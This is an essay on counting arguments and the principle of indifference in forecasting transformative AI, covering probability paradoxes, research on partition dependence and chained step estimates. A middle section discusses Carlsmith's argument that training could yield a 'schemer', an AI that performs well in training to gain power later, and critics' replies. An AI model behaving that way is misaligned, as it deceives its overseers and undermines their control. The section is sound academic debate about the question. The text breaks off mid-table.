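Van Fraassen's standard example is a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. The probability that a cube has an edge shorter than 1 cm depends on whether we treat all lengths, all areas or all volumes as equally likely. If all edge lengths are equally likely, the probability is 1/2. The faces have areas of up to 4 cm², and an edge under 1 cm means a face under 1 cm², so if all areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. Volumes run up to 8 cm³, so if all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8.

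The mathematician Joseph Bertrand found the same problem in the nineteenth century. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it, and got 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 depending on what he took to be random. In the passage Norton quotes, he concluded that none of the answers was right or wrong, because the question was badly posed.

Forecasts of economic growth have this ambiguity too. Suppose someone knows only that the world economy will grow by between 2% and 30% a year once AI has matured, and calls anything above 10% transformative. If all growth rates are equally likely, the chance of transformative growth is 20/28, or 71%. Growth can also be measured by the economy's doubling time, which is about 35 years at 2%, 7.3 years at 10% and 2.6 years at 30%. If all doubling times are equally likely, the chance is 14%.

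Some mathematicians and physicists have tried to save the principle by asking which changes of description should not affect the probabilities. If the unit of measurement should not matter, for example, then the range from 1 to 10 must be as probable as the range from 10 to 100. Van Fraassen shows that this rule gives consistent answers in the cube example. Among cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm, the chance of an edge under 2 cm is 63% whether one works with lengths or areas. In the growth example, the rule gives about 40% for either description.

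The rule gives inconsistent answers for a glass holding 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. Applying it to the share of water gives a 27% chance that at least half is water, while applying it to the ratio of wine to water gives 50%. The result also depends on where the range ends. If growth could be as low as 0.5% instead of 2%, the chance of transformative growth falls from about 40% to about 27%. So the forecaster needs a good reason to choose one lower limit over the other, which a completely ignorant forecaster would not have.

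### Four ways to list the same futures

With AI the choice of list can produce almost any answer.

| How the list divides the future | Entries with transformative AI | Entries without | Probability from counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives by 2040, or it doesn't | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Stagnation, steady state or singularity | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| A hundred futures, one of them transformative | 1 | 99 | 1% |
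| Four technical routes at three speeds each, and three other futures | 12 | 3 | 80% |

The second row uses Fisher and Severini's growth regimes and counts only the singularity as transformative. In the last row, the four routes might be larger language models, simulated brains, AI that learns in robot bodies, and some method nobody has thought of yet, each arriving slowly, steadily or suddenly. A sceptic who dislikes the 80% can divide each of the three other futures by four states of the world economy and four states of relations between America and China. That makes 48 futures without transformative AI and brings its probability down to 20%. Neither side has learned anything about AI along the way. (Psychologists have found that people's own estimates also shift with how a list divides the possibilities, so a count may feel right to the person who drew it up.)

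Requiring every entry to be equally detailed does not help, because the result still depends on how we write the questions that describe each future. Suppose we use ten yes-or-no questions, which gives 1,024 equally detailed futures. If one of the questions is "Does transformative AI arrive by 2040?", half of the futures include it. If transformative AI instead requires a yes to three particular questions, an eighth of them do. If it arrives unless all three answers are no, seven eighths do.

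Keynes's restriction would rule out all of these lists, since anyone can split any of their entries further. That avoids the contradictions, but it also means that counting the scenarios no longer gives a probability.

### Alexander's starship

Scott Alexander illustrates this on Astral Codex Ten with a story in which astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. The aliens may want to share their technology, study us, convert us to their religion, or buy uranium for their reactor and leave. They may like a temperature of 800°F and be on their way to Venus. They may have died long ago. Alexander lists dozens more possibilities, and in the last one the aliens kill everyone. Treating the possibilities as equally likely gives a risk of 1%, and a longer list could bring it below 0.5%.

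The example is aimed at Cowen's essay and concerns human extinction, not whether transformative AI will arrive. But the counting works the same way for both questions, and both of Alexander's complaints still apply.

He first objects that the entries are not equally specific. He asks whether aliens whose religion makes them give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years should count as one scenario, just as aliens who want to study us do. Lists of AI futures also mix broad and specific entries when they put "AI progress stalls" beside "an American company automates its own research in 2029 and China steals the model".

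He also complains that the entries are not equally likely, and making them equally specific would not fix this. "Transformative AI comes from language models by 2040" and "transformative AI comes from scanned human brains by 2040" are about equally detailed, but language models already write software, and nobody has scanned and run a human brain. A forecaster who knows this has a reason to think the first is more likely, and the principle of indifference applies only when there is no such reason.

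The scenarios on the starship list overlap too, since the missionaries might also kill everyone. The story assumes that astronomers have already seen something enormous and alarming, so a sceptic could fairly object to using it to show that AI is dangerous. But its criticism of counting holds even if astronomers have seen nothing. Someone who lists a hundred things that might happen tomorrow, including an alien landing, and treats them as equally likely would give the landing a 1% chance, which is absurdly high.

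### When counting works

Counting has a legitimate use in physics. If a box holds 100 gas molecules, each in the left or right half, there are 2 to the 100th power possible arrangements. If all of them are equally likely, there is about a 96% chance that between 40 and 60 molecules are on the left, and practically no chance that all 100 are. Statistical mechanics, which explains heat and pressure by the motion of molecules, makes predictions this way, and experiments confirm them. Philosophers still argue about why treating the arrangements as equally likely is right, but the constant mixing of the molecules makes it plausible.

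Van Fraassen's chapter describes an even more striking success. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a floor of parallel lines would cross one of them. If the lines are two needle-lengths apart, and all angles and all distances from a line get equal weight, the answer is 1/π, or about 32%. Many needle-dropping experiments since then have closely matched this. Giving equal weight to how far the needle extends towards the line, instead of to its angle, yields 1/4, which is wrong. There is a reason to prefer angles even before the experiment, because turning the floor should make no difference and only the calculation with angles respects this. Van Fraassen adds that the success still depends on real needles behaving as the model assumes, which nobody can establish by thought alone.

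So the best defence of counting AI futures would identify a process that makes them roughly equally likely, as throwing does for the faces of a die. It is hard to see what that process could be, because people are trying to choose which future happens. Companies spend enormous sums to bring one kind about, and other people campaign to prevent it. How often an outcome appears on a list is poor evidence of how hard anyone is trying to reach it, or whether they can.

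A very low probability from counting scenarios can even be evidence against weighting them equally. In the 1730s Daniel Bernoulli considered the six known planets, all of which orbit within 7.5 degrees of the plane of the Sun's equator. The angle could have been as large as 90 degrees, so he put the chance of this arrangement at (1/12)^6, about 3 in 10 million, and concluded that something other than chance had lined the planets up. Likewise, if nearly all the ways to arrange silicon fail to make a working chip, this shows that chip factories must be precise, but it is very little evidence about whether chips exist.

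Calendar years and the computing power used to train AI are two candidates for a natural way to divide up AI futures, but they can give different probabilities. Suppose transformative AI is certain to arrive between 2027 and 2126. If each year is equally likely, it has a 14% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. Suppose instead that each tenfold increase in computing power is equally likely to bring it, and that computing power grows tenfold every two years until the end of 2034 and every ten years after that. The chance of arrival by the end of 2040 is then about 35%. These growth rates are invented, but the choice between the two methods is real. It depends on whether computing power drives progress in AI, which is a question about evidence, so anyone who can answer it is no longer assigning equal probabilities out of ignorance.

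Counting every possible arrangement of the Earth's atoms doesn't help either. Nearly all of them contain no AI, but nearly all also contain no cities or people, so this count would have ruled out the present too.

Giving equal weight to the most detailed descriptions also makes it impossible to learn from evidence. Suppose a bag holds four balls, each black or white. If all 16 combinations are equally likely and the first three balls drawn are black, the chance that the fourth is black is still 1/2. If instead every number of black balls from zero to four is equally likely, the chance rises to 4/5. Keynes's restriction supports giving equal weight to the 16 combinations. A forecaster who does the same for four kinds of work that AI either will or will not master, and who sees AI master three of them, must still give the fourth a chance of 1/2. Few people on either side of the argument think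 that progress in AI so far is that uninformative.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists had a version of this argument in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, had published a set of scenarios for future emissions. It declined to assign them probabilities and said that none was the most likely. The panel then projected that the world would warm by between 1.4 and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100. A reader could not tell how likely warming of 5.8°C was.

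The climatologist Stephen Schneider complained that if the experts gave no probabilities, everyone else would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, objected that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements. Nobody can rerun a century of social and economic history, they argued, so expert guesses about it would only look precise.

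Wigley and Raper (2001), in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, estimated the probabilities of different amounts of warming. They combined uncertainty about emissions, the climate's sensitivity, the carbon cycle, ocean mixing and the effect of aerosols. They found a 90% chance that warming would fall between 1.7 and 4.9°C if governments did nothing to limit it, and very low probabilities at both ends of the IPCC's range. Because the scenario authors had not named a most likely case, Wigley and Raper assumed that all 35 emissions scenarios were equally likely.

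In a press release from NCAR (2001), the American atmospheric research centre where he worked, Tom Wigley explained that planning is hard "if all scenarios are believed to be equally likely". He was talking about temperatures, though he had just assumed that the emissions scenarios were equally likely. Equal weights for the emissions scenarios produce unequal probabilities for warming, since the scenarios cluster in some places and the most extreme warming needs several things to go wrong together.

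The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) later called the equal weights the most controversial assumption in the study. The weights are questionable because the scenario writers wanted to show a range of possible worlds and had no reason to include more scenarios of the kinds they thought likely. The scenarios also fall into four storylines. If one storyline has ten scenarios and another has five, equal weights make the first twice as likely, perhaps only because more teams modelled it. Weighting the storylines equally instead would give a different distribution from the same material.

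Still, Wigley and Raper's calculation is more defensible than a count of AI futures. They stated openly that they weighted the emissions scenarios equally, so others could replace that assumption, and Webster and colleagues later started from probabilities for the emissions themselves. Wigley and Raper's main conclusion also probably does not depend heavily on the exact weights. Very high warming requires both high emissions and a sensitive climate, and this combination stays fairly unlikely unless one puts most of the weight on the highest emissions. Equal weights are a harmless convenience when the result holds across a wide range of reasonable weights, but the result of counting AI futures can move from 1% to 80% depending on which futures are listed.

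### Counting the goals an AI might have

Pessimists about AI also make a counting argument, but theirs is about deception and loss of control, and they assume that advanced AI will exist. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether training could produce a "schemer", an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

Suppose a company trains an AI to collect gold coins. An AI that does as intended has to want gold coins, or something very close to that. A schemer could want nearly anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or universal happiness, because any of these goals could give it a reason to collect coins now and avoid suspicion. So among the AIs that score well in training, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers. The strict version of the counting argument concludes that, without further information, training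 will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith does not accept this step as it stands. If Bob eats out in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we may be wrong to guess that he eats Chinese food, because he may love Mexican food. Training may likewise favor one kind of AI, however many possible AIs there are of each kind. Carlsmith also borrows Ben Garfinkel's example that most arrangements of car parts are not cars, yet factories routinely build cars. To show how quickly selection can overcome a count, he supposes that 2 to the 100th power goals lead to scheming for every goal that does not. If each small adjustment in training can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 adjustments are enough to overcome this ratio, and a very large training run may make more than a million.

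He does give weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for an AI to end up scheming, so without a good reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this argument is informal, but he still uses the number of goals that would lead to a behavior to separate scheming from stranger ideas. For example, an AI could also behave well in training to get its developers a pay rise, but so few goals would lead it to do this that he sees no need to take the idea seriously.

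Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied with a parody of the argument. A network overfits when it memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. There are vastly more ways to overfit than to learn the real pattern, so by the same reasoning, networks should nearly always overfit. Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums, even though almost all the rules that fit those sums get nearly every other sum wrong. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the number of rules that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits. They also cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Such networks exist, often close to the good ones, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

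They argue that both arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, whose results depend on how one divides the outcomes. They think Carlsmith's hazy argument fails in the same way as the strict one, because it also starts from roughly equal weights and spreads them over an ill-defined set of "ways". They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

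Several commenters on the essay thought the parody counted the wrong thing. Training adjusts a network's numerical settings, and many more settings produce simple rules than complicated ones. If one counts settings instead of rules, the argument implies that networks will generalise. Work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, which Carlsmith describes, offers some evidence for this picture. It suggests that, at least in some cases, training behaves roughly as if it drew random settings until it found some that performed well. That would be a real generating process, which a counting argument needs and which nobody has found for AI futures in general. But one commenter asked what counting adds once simplicity determines how much weight each rule gets.

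Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope in a long comment. He said it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had trained large networks, and that a reasonable guess can turn out wrong. In the Bob example, learning that Bob went golfing in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses shows that counting failed for his hobbies, but it tells us little about where he eats. Carlsmith argued that showing that training avoids schemers requires saying what training selects for and why schemers lack it. He granted that direct evidence of this kind would matter much more than the count, and said he would happily give the count less attention if such evidence existed.

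He also asked his critics about a murder in a town of 1,000 people where nothing points to anyone in particular. Surely each resident should get a small probability? They replied that a detective should use whatever evidence there is, such as age and sex, and that individual people are the natural unit here because we care about convicting the right person, whereas goals have no natural unit. I find this persuasive against the strict argument, but it does not justify Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1%.

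Rejecting a bad argument for expecting schemers leaves open how likely schemers are, so the low estimate has to rest on separate claims about what training favours.

### The objection cuts both ways

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the blogger Gyges compares such reasoning to a creationist argument about proteins. Creationists count the possible proteins, note that only a tiny fraction work, and conclude that evolution could never have found a working one. This ignores that evolution keeps proteins that work and modifies them. The proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% similar, so once one existed, small changes were enough to produce the other.

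Gyges finds the same mistake in pessimists who stress that the space of possible minds is vast and that little of it is friendly to humans. Developers start from existing systems and human data and test what they build, rather than picking minds from that space at random. The result may still be unsafe, since people can search carefully and find the wrong thing, but the size of the space is not enough to support the pessimists' conclusion.

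Gyges also criticizes a 2024 paper in which Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that no one can feasibly achieve human-like intelligence by learning from data. Gyges reads the proof as relying on the number of situations that can come up in conversation, around 10^270 in fifteen minutes. Gyges answers that nearly all of these are nonsense that no sensible system would consider, and that the same reasoning would rule out phone autocorrect.

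A sceptic who rejects the pessimists' argument because training does not make all goals equally likely should also accept that possible futures are not equally likely. A pessimist who dismisses the 1% starship example likewise needs a better reason to expect disaster than the number of goals an AI could have.

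## How the way a list is drawn up changes estimates

People who doubt transformative AI usually estimate its likelihood by thinking through the possibilities they can name and settling on a number that feels right. Few literally count possible futures and divide. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how much such estimates depend on the list of possibilities people are shown, and the effect is often large.

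### A car that will not start

Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to sort the things that can go wrong with a machine. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked novices and experts to judge the probabilities of various reasons a car might fail to start. The tree had branches such as the battery and the ignition system, and a last branch for all other causes. Some participants saw a pruned tree that left out several branches. The missing causes belonged under "all other causes", so the probability given to that branch should have risen by their whole share. It rose by less, and the rest went to the other branches still shown.

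The researchers also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two branches. Adding detail to the tree as a whole had only a small effect.

A sceptic's list of ways the world could do without transformative AI usually ends with "or something else", and so does an enthusiast's list of ways to build it. If sceptics and enthusiasts treat that last entry as the participants treated theirs, both will give too little weight to the possibilities they didn't name.

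### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of such results. In their theory people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support s(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

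P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If someone unpacks A into two exclusive parts, A₁ and A₂, the theory holds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂),

because naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. Unpacking an outcome therefore raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

Suppose a forecaster gives "transformative AI by 2040" a support of 3 and "no transformative AI by 2040" a support of 7, and so forecasts a 30% chance of transformative AI by then. A sceptic unpacks the second description into a technical stall, a ban, a war over chip factories and a collapse in investment, and its support rises to 10. The forecast falls to 3/13, or 23%. If an enthusiast instead unpacks the first description into several routes, and its support rises to 5, the forecast rises to 5/12, or 42%. The forecaster may already have known about all of these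 possibilities.

The theory also predicts that two complementary probabilities will sum to 1, but that separate judgments of three or more exclusive outcomes can sum to more. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, reports that experts who worked through scenarios of a country's future gave the possible outcomes probabilities that totalled more than 1. The effect was strongest among the experts most open to competing views, who were otherwise the better forecasters. Thinking of more scenarios, which people often recommend to reduce overconfidence, made their probabilities less coherent.

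Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people sometimes rate a detailed story as more probable than a plain claim it contains, even though the story can't be true unless the claim is. How often people make this mistake varies with the story. Those who make it could find a month-by-month account of how AI takes over research more likely than the bare statement that it does.

### The pull towards equal shares

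Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that forgotten possibilities can't be the whole explanation. They think people start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. This leads to "partition dependence", where estimates vary with how the list divides the possibilities.

In *Experimental Business Research Volume III*, Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) describe one of their experiments, in which people judged the chance that the next top-ranked business school would be one other than Wharton. Estimates did not rise when this was spelled out as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school", but they did when each of those schools had its own line. This counts against a simple reading of support theory, at least when the parts are obvious. It also suggests that a sceptic who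 mentions bans, wars and stalls in one sentence may move readers less than one who gives each a separate entry.

Another experiment used MBA students who had studied probability and decision trees. They estimated the probability that two stock indexes, the American NASDAQ and the Jakarta index, would end the year in each of several ranges. The last digit of each student's phone number determined which index went with which set of ranges. One set had a single range for "4,000 or below", and the other split it into three. For Jakarta, which most of the students knew nothing about, the median probability of a close at or below 4,000 was 25% with one range and 75% with three, exactly what they would get by giving every range the same probability. For the NASDAQ, which they knew fairly well, the median was 25% with one range and 50% with three.

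The way a list was divided also changed experts' estimates. Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose subject is how to make such estimates, how many members the society would have in five years. When "more than 1,000" was one of five ranges, members gave it a median probability of 12%. When four of the five ranges were above 1,000, the total for those four was 27%.

The wording of a question can have a similar effect even without a list. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked students at the University of Chicago how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, and the median answer was 30%. When they asked how likely it was that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, the median was 15%.

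In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated several of these studies with 603 Americans recruited online. The table gives the median answers.

| Event | Wording that suggests two possibilities | Wording that suggests a longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 24% | 15% |
| Michigan wins the scoring title in a lacrosse league of seven teams | 20% | 15% |
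| IBM rises more than the 29 other stocks in the Dow Jones index | 10% | 5% |
| The warmest day of the week is a weekday | 60% | 71% |
| A company hiring 10 of its 100 applicants offers one of them a job | 70% | 50% |

All the medians moved in the expected direction, but most effects were smaller than in the original studies, and the IBM difference was not statistically significant. Participants also chose between a guaranteed $10 and a bet that paid $50 if IBM came top. The wording had no detectable effect on that choice, although it did in the original study. Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records it as mixed. The effect is probably real, but it may be weaker than the early studies suggested.

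People may also count more explicitly than this. In *Partition–Edit–Count*, Fox and Levav found that people judging conditional probabilities typically divide the possibilities into interchangeable cases, strike out those that the new information excludes, and report the share that remains. Someone who did this with AI futures would be making the scenario-counting argument in their head.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* models people as drawing a few examples from memory and combining them with a starting assumption that all the options are equally likely. People with fewer examples rely more on that assumption, which would explain why the students' estimates for Jakarta matched the equal shares and their estimates for the NASDAQ did not. On this more charitable account, the pull toward equal shares is a sensible response to knowing little. But the assumption still comes from the list,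 and whoever wrote the list may know no more than the reader.

### Traders do it too

Economists might expect money and competition to remove the bias. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) looked for it in prediction markets, where the price of a bet can be read as a probability. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, describes the experiments in detail.

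In a laboratory experiment, 192 people traded bets on financial, sports and weather events. The researchers divided the possible values of each event into four intervals, then merged the two lowest for one group and the two highest for the other. For the temperature in Münster, a bet on 20 to 23.9°C traded at 0.354 and a bet on 24°C or more at 0.496, a total of 0.85. The other group's single bet on 20°C or more traded at 0.707. On average, splitting an interval raised its total price by 0.267 for finance, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather.

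In a second experiment, which lasted several weeks, 456 people bet on basketball and football results. Splitting an interval raised its judged probability by a median of 0.20 for basketball and 0.15 for football.

The researchers also examined markets they had not set up. In 153 markets on economic statistics, prices predicted the figures adequately but leaned towards equal probabilities. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, traders in such markets included well-informed professionals at major financial institutions. At racetracks, bettors rated long shots more highly when fewer horses ran. This is what one would expect if they leaned towards equal probabilities, since each horse's equal share is larger in a smaller field. The racetrack data are weaker evidence than the experiments, because small races may differ from large ones in other ways. Together, the four sets of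 results are hard to explain without partition dependence.

A prediction market on when AGI will arrive could have the same problem. If it offers a separate bet for each year up to 2035 and a single bet for all later years, its prices may be biased towards early dates even if none of its traders are AGI enthusiasts.

### Every task or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times, and the results contain a gap that looks like an effect of wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which 1,714 researchers forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. When the survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast from 774 answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. Either milestone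 would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, and the instructions for both questions were to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

The dates are hard to reconcile. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for every occupation should be no later than the date for every task. Yet it was 69 years later. The gap is much larger than the effect of a year of news, since the date for every task moved only 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in the 2016 survey, where the 50% date was 122 years away for every occupation and about 45 years away for every task.

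According to the survey report, the cause is unknown. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. This may have worked like unpacking the alternative, because each difficult job is a separate reason why full automation could take longer. But only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or had adoption in mind despite the instructions. A clean test would vary one of these factors at a time.

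The same survey contains a better-controlled comparison. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. Others gave the probability that it would be reached within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that can do every task, the 50% date was 17 years away (2040) with the first format and 34 years away (2057) with the second. Earlier surveys had found the same pattern. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the survey gave them equal weight, and the published date of 2047 partly reflects that choice.

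Wording doesn't always affect estimates so much. The survey asked about human extinction or severe disempowerment in three ways, and the median estimates were all 5% or 10%.

### How far a list could move a forecast

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, describe a judged probability as a mixture of what a person believes and an equal share for each entry on the list. For an outcome that covers k of the n entries, this gives

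judged probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × k/n,

where w is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. The two medians from the Decision Analysis Society fit this formula if w is 25% and the underlying belief is about 9%. The students' medians give a w of 50% for the NASDAQ and 100% for Jakarta. These are rough figures, since the medians come from different people.

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI by 2040 a 30% chance, then reads a list of a hundred futures in which only one includes it. If the forecaster gives the list's proportion a weight (w) of 25%, the estimate falls to 23%. *60+ Possible Futures*, where about 70% of the entries include AGI, would instead raise the estimate from 30% to 40%, if AGI counts as transformative. With a w of 50%, the two estimates would be 16% and 50%.

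A long list of futures without transformative AI can lower estimates, and a long list of routes to it can raise them, by enough to matter. Neither list would move this forecaster nearly as far as strict counting, which gives 1% for the first and 70% for the second. The experiments show that a sceptic's low number may partly reflect who wrote the list, but they cannot show that the number is wrong, because a person with a biased method may still end up close to the truth.

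### What helps, and how much

The simplest remedy is to check that the probabilities of exclusive outcomes sum to 1. This catches errors like the ones Tetlock found, but it doesn't show which probabilities are wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI 30% and each of four other futures 25%, for a total of 130%. Scaling everything down in proportion cuts transformative AI to 23%. If the 30% was sound and only the other four estimates were too high, the scaled figure for transformative AI is too low.

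Checking whether estimates add up to 100% can also miss partition dependence entirely. In Ding and Feldman's study, people who saw one wording gave an average of 57% to the warmest day falling on a weekday and 45% to the weekend, while those who saw the other wording gave 67% and 33%. Both pairs add up to roughly 100%, though the groups disagree by about ten points. Only one of the ten pairs of averages that Ding and Feldman compared clearly failed to sum to 100%.

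Estimating under several different partitions works better, because a large gap between the answers shows how much the list affects them. Averaging the answers is less reliable, because it averages their biases without removing them. For the Decision Analysis Society, the average of 12% and 27% is about 20%, but if the formula above is right, the underlying belief was about 9%, lower than either estimate. Clemen and Ulu instead use their model to correct the estimates, and report preliminary evidence that this reduces the bias.

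*Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) also recommends correcting answers with a model, because it found that careful questionnaire design was not enough. Letting people express their uncertainty doesn't help much either. In two studies, *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that untrained people who gave a lower and an upper probability still showed partition dependence, although they could have avoided it by giving a wide range.

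Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking had smaller effects when people judged how often something happens instead of how probable it is. Frequency judgments are hard to use for transformative AI, which will arrive once or not at all, but a forecaster can still unpack both sides. In the example with supports of 3 and 7, unpacking both outcomes gives 5/15, or 33%, which is close to the original 30%. The two effects may not always cancel this closely, but an estimate made with only one side unpacked is likely to lean toward that side.

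Knowledge of the subject reduces the bias more dependably than any of these checks, but doesn't eliminate it. In an experiment by See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2004), people watched coloured shapes flash on a screen and then estimated how often each had appeared. Their estimates were biased towards a quarter for each of the four shapes and a half for each of the two colours. When the researchers showed the shapes more slowly and repeated them more often, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

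## Multiplying required steps and adding up obstacles

Some sceptics go further than listing futures and identify the steps that would have to happen before transformative AI could arrive, estimate the chance of each, and multiply the estimates. This method uses evidence that a count of scenarios ignores, such as how fast chips are improving, and its arithmetic is correct. The hard part is choosing steps that the outcome really requires and estimating the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones succeeded.

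### The chain rule

As with the details of a story, the probability that several events all happen is the product of each one's probability given the earlier ones. If P(B | A) stands for the probability of B given A, then for three events

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

This is the chain rule, which holds for any events in any order, whether or not they are independent. Multiplying probabilities requires independence only when the later factors are not conditioned on the earlier events, though people sometimes object that it always does.

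Ignoring dependencies between steps can cause large errors. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody discovers the algorithms for human-level AI, and that chip production has a 60% chance of tripling if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. The overall chance that chip production triples is then 35%. Multiplying 50% by 35%, as if the two were independent, gives 17.5%, but the chance of both is 50% times 60%, or 30%.

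The product equals the probability of transformative AI only if every step is necessary and the steps together are enough. It is too high if transformative AI also needs something that isn't on the list, and too low if transformative AI could arrive without one of the steps, since the product leaves out the worlds where that happens.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders applied the chain rule in an essay for Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. The contest's definition required AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and the judges put the chance of such AI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

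Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read this definition strictly. AI must already be working on a large scale by the deadline, at no more than $25 an hour, including the cost of any robot bodies. An AI as intelligent as a human that wrote best-sellers and advised governments would not count if it were too expensive for ordinary work. AI that did half of all human work cheaply would not count either. Their standard is much stricter than Karnofsky's, which AI could meet just by doing the work of scientists.

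They list ten steps and estimate each one given the steps before it.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots become widely available | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
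| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

They support their 60% estimate for algorithms with four tasks that looked easier than AGI but still proved hard. Robots walked badly, and a decade of work had failed to make a simulated worm with 302 neurons crawl. They collected 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, and graded 27 as too optimistic and four as undecided. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, but in 2022 there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. As reasons for optimism, they note that researchers had invented powerful new kinds of neural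 network within a decade, and that twenty years remained.

The 40% for learning is based on how long practice takes. People need 20 to 30 years to become skilled workers, and they learn mostly by trial and error. An AI chef that refines a soufflé after each attempt has to wait for each one to bake, however fast its chips are. Simulations, recordings of people at work, or many copies that share what they learn might avoid this delay, but the method would have to work for nearly every job.

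They base their cost estimate on the human brain, which they think does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second. At that rate, a human-level AI on 2023 hardware would cost about $1 million an hour, and costs would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000. They expect better hardware to cut costs by no more than a factor of about 100 within 15 years. The rest would have to come from AI needing less computation than a brain. They are very unsure how much it will need. Their range runs from a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation to ten thousand times as much, and they see a 20% chance that the true figure falls outside it.

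### Their defence of the method

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they discuss two ways this could mislead, one of which is overlooking parallel routes. They reply that they kept the steps generic, so that "people invent the algorithms" covers any algorithm that works. Their only firm technical assumption is that the AI will run on semiconductor chips powered by electricity. They compare forecasting to crossing a foggy forest where boulders block some of the paths, so neither one blocked path nor one promising path shows whether anyone will get across in time.

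The other danger is estimating the later steps as if the earlier ones had not happened, which they say they also avoided. In a world on course for transformative AI, they expect people to build chip factories and power stations much faster than otherwise. They also expect governments to regulate more, rivals to be more likely to start wars, and engineered pandemics to be more likely but natural ones to be less of a threat.

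The essay then applies the same steps to 2100 and gets 41%. With that much time, slow learning no longer matters, the chance of enough chips rises to 99%, and a war or depression could delay AI by decades without making it miss the deadline. This is good evidence that the framework can produce a high number. It also makes the essay less useful to a sceptic, since its low estimate comes mostly from the early deadline. In the discussion that followed, one author guessed 3% for 2053.

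Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to try their own numbers and predict that most readers will struggle to get above 10% for 2043. Doubling all five software and hardware estimates, each capped at 100%, and assuming that neither people nor AI will choose to slow down gives 14%. They call these assumptions extreme. But small changes to the estimates have a large combined effect when there are many steps, as the table shows for steps that all have the same conditional probability.

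| Probability of each step | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
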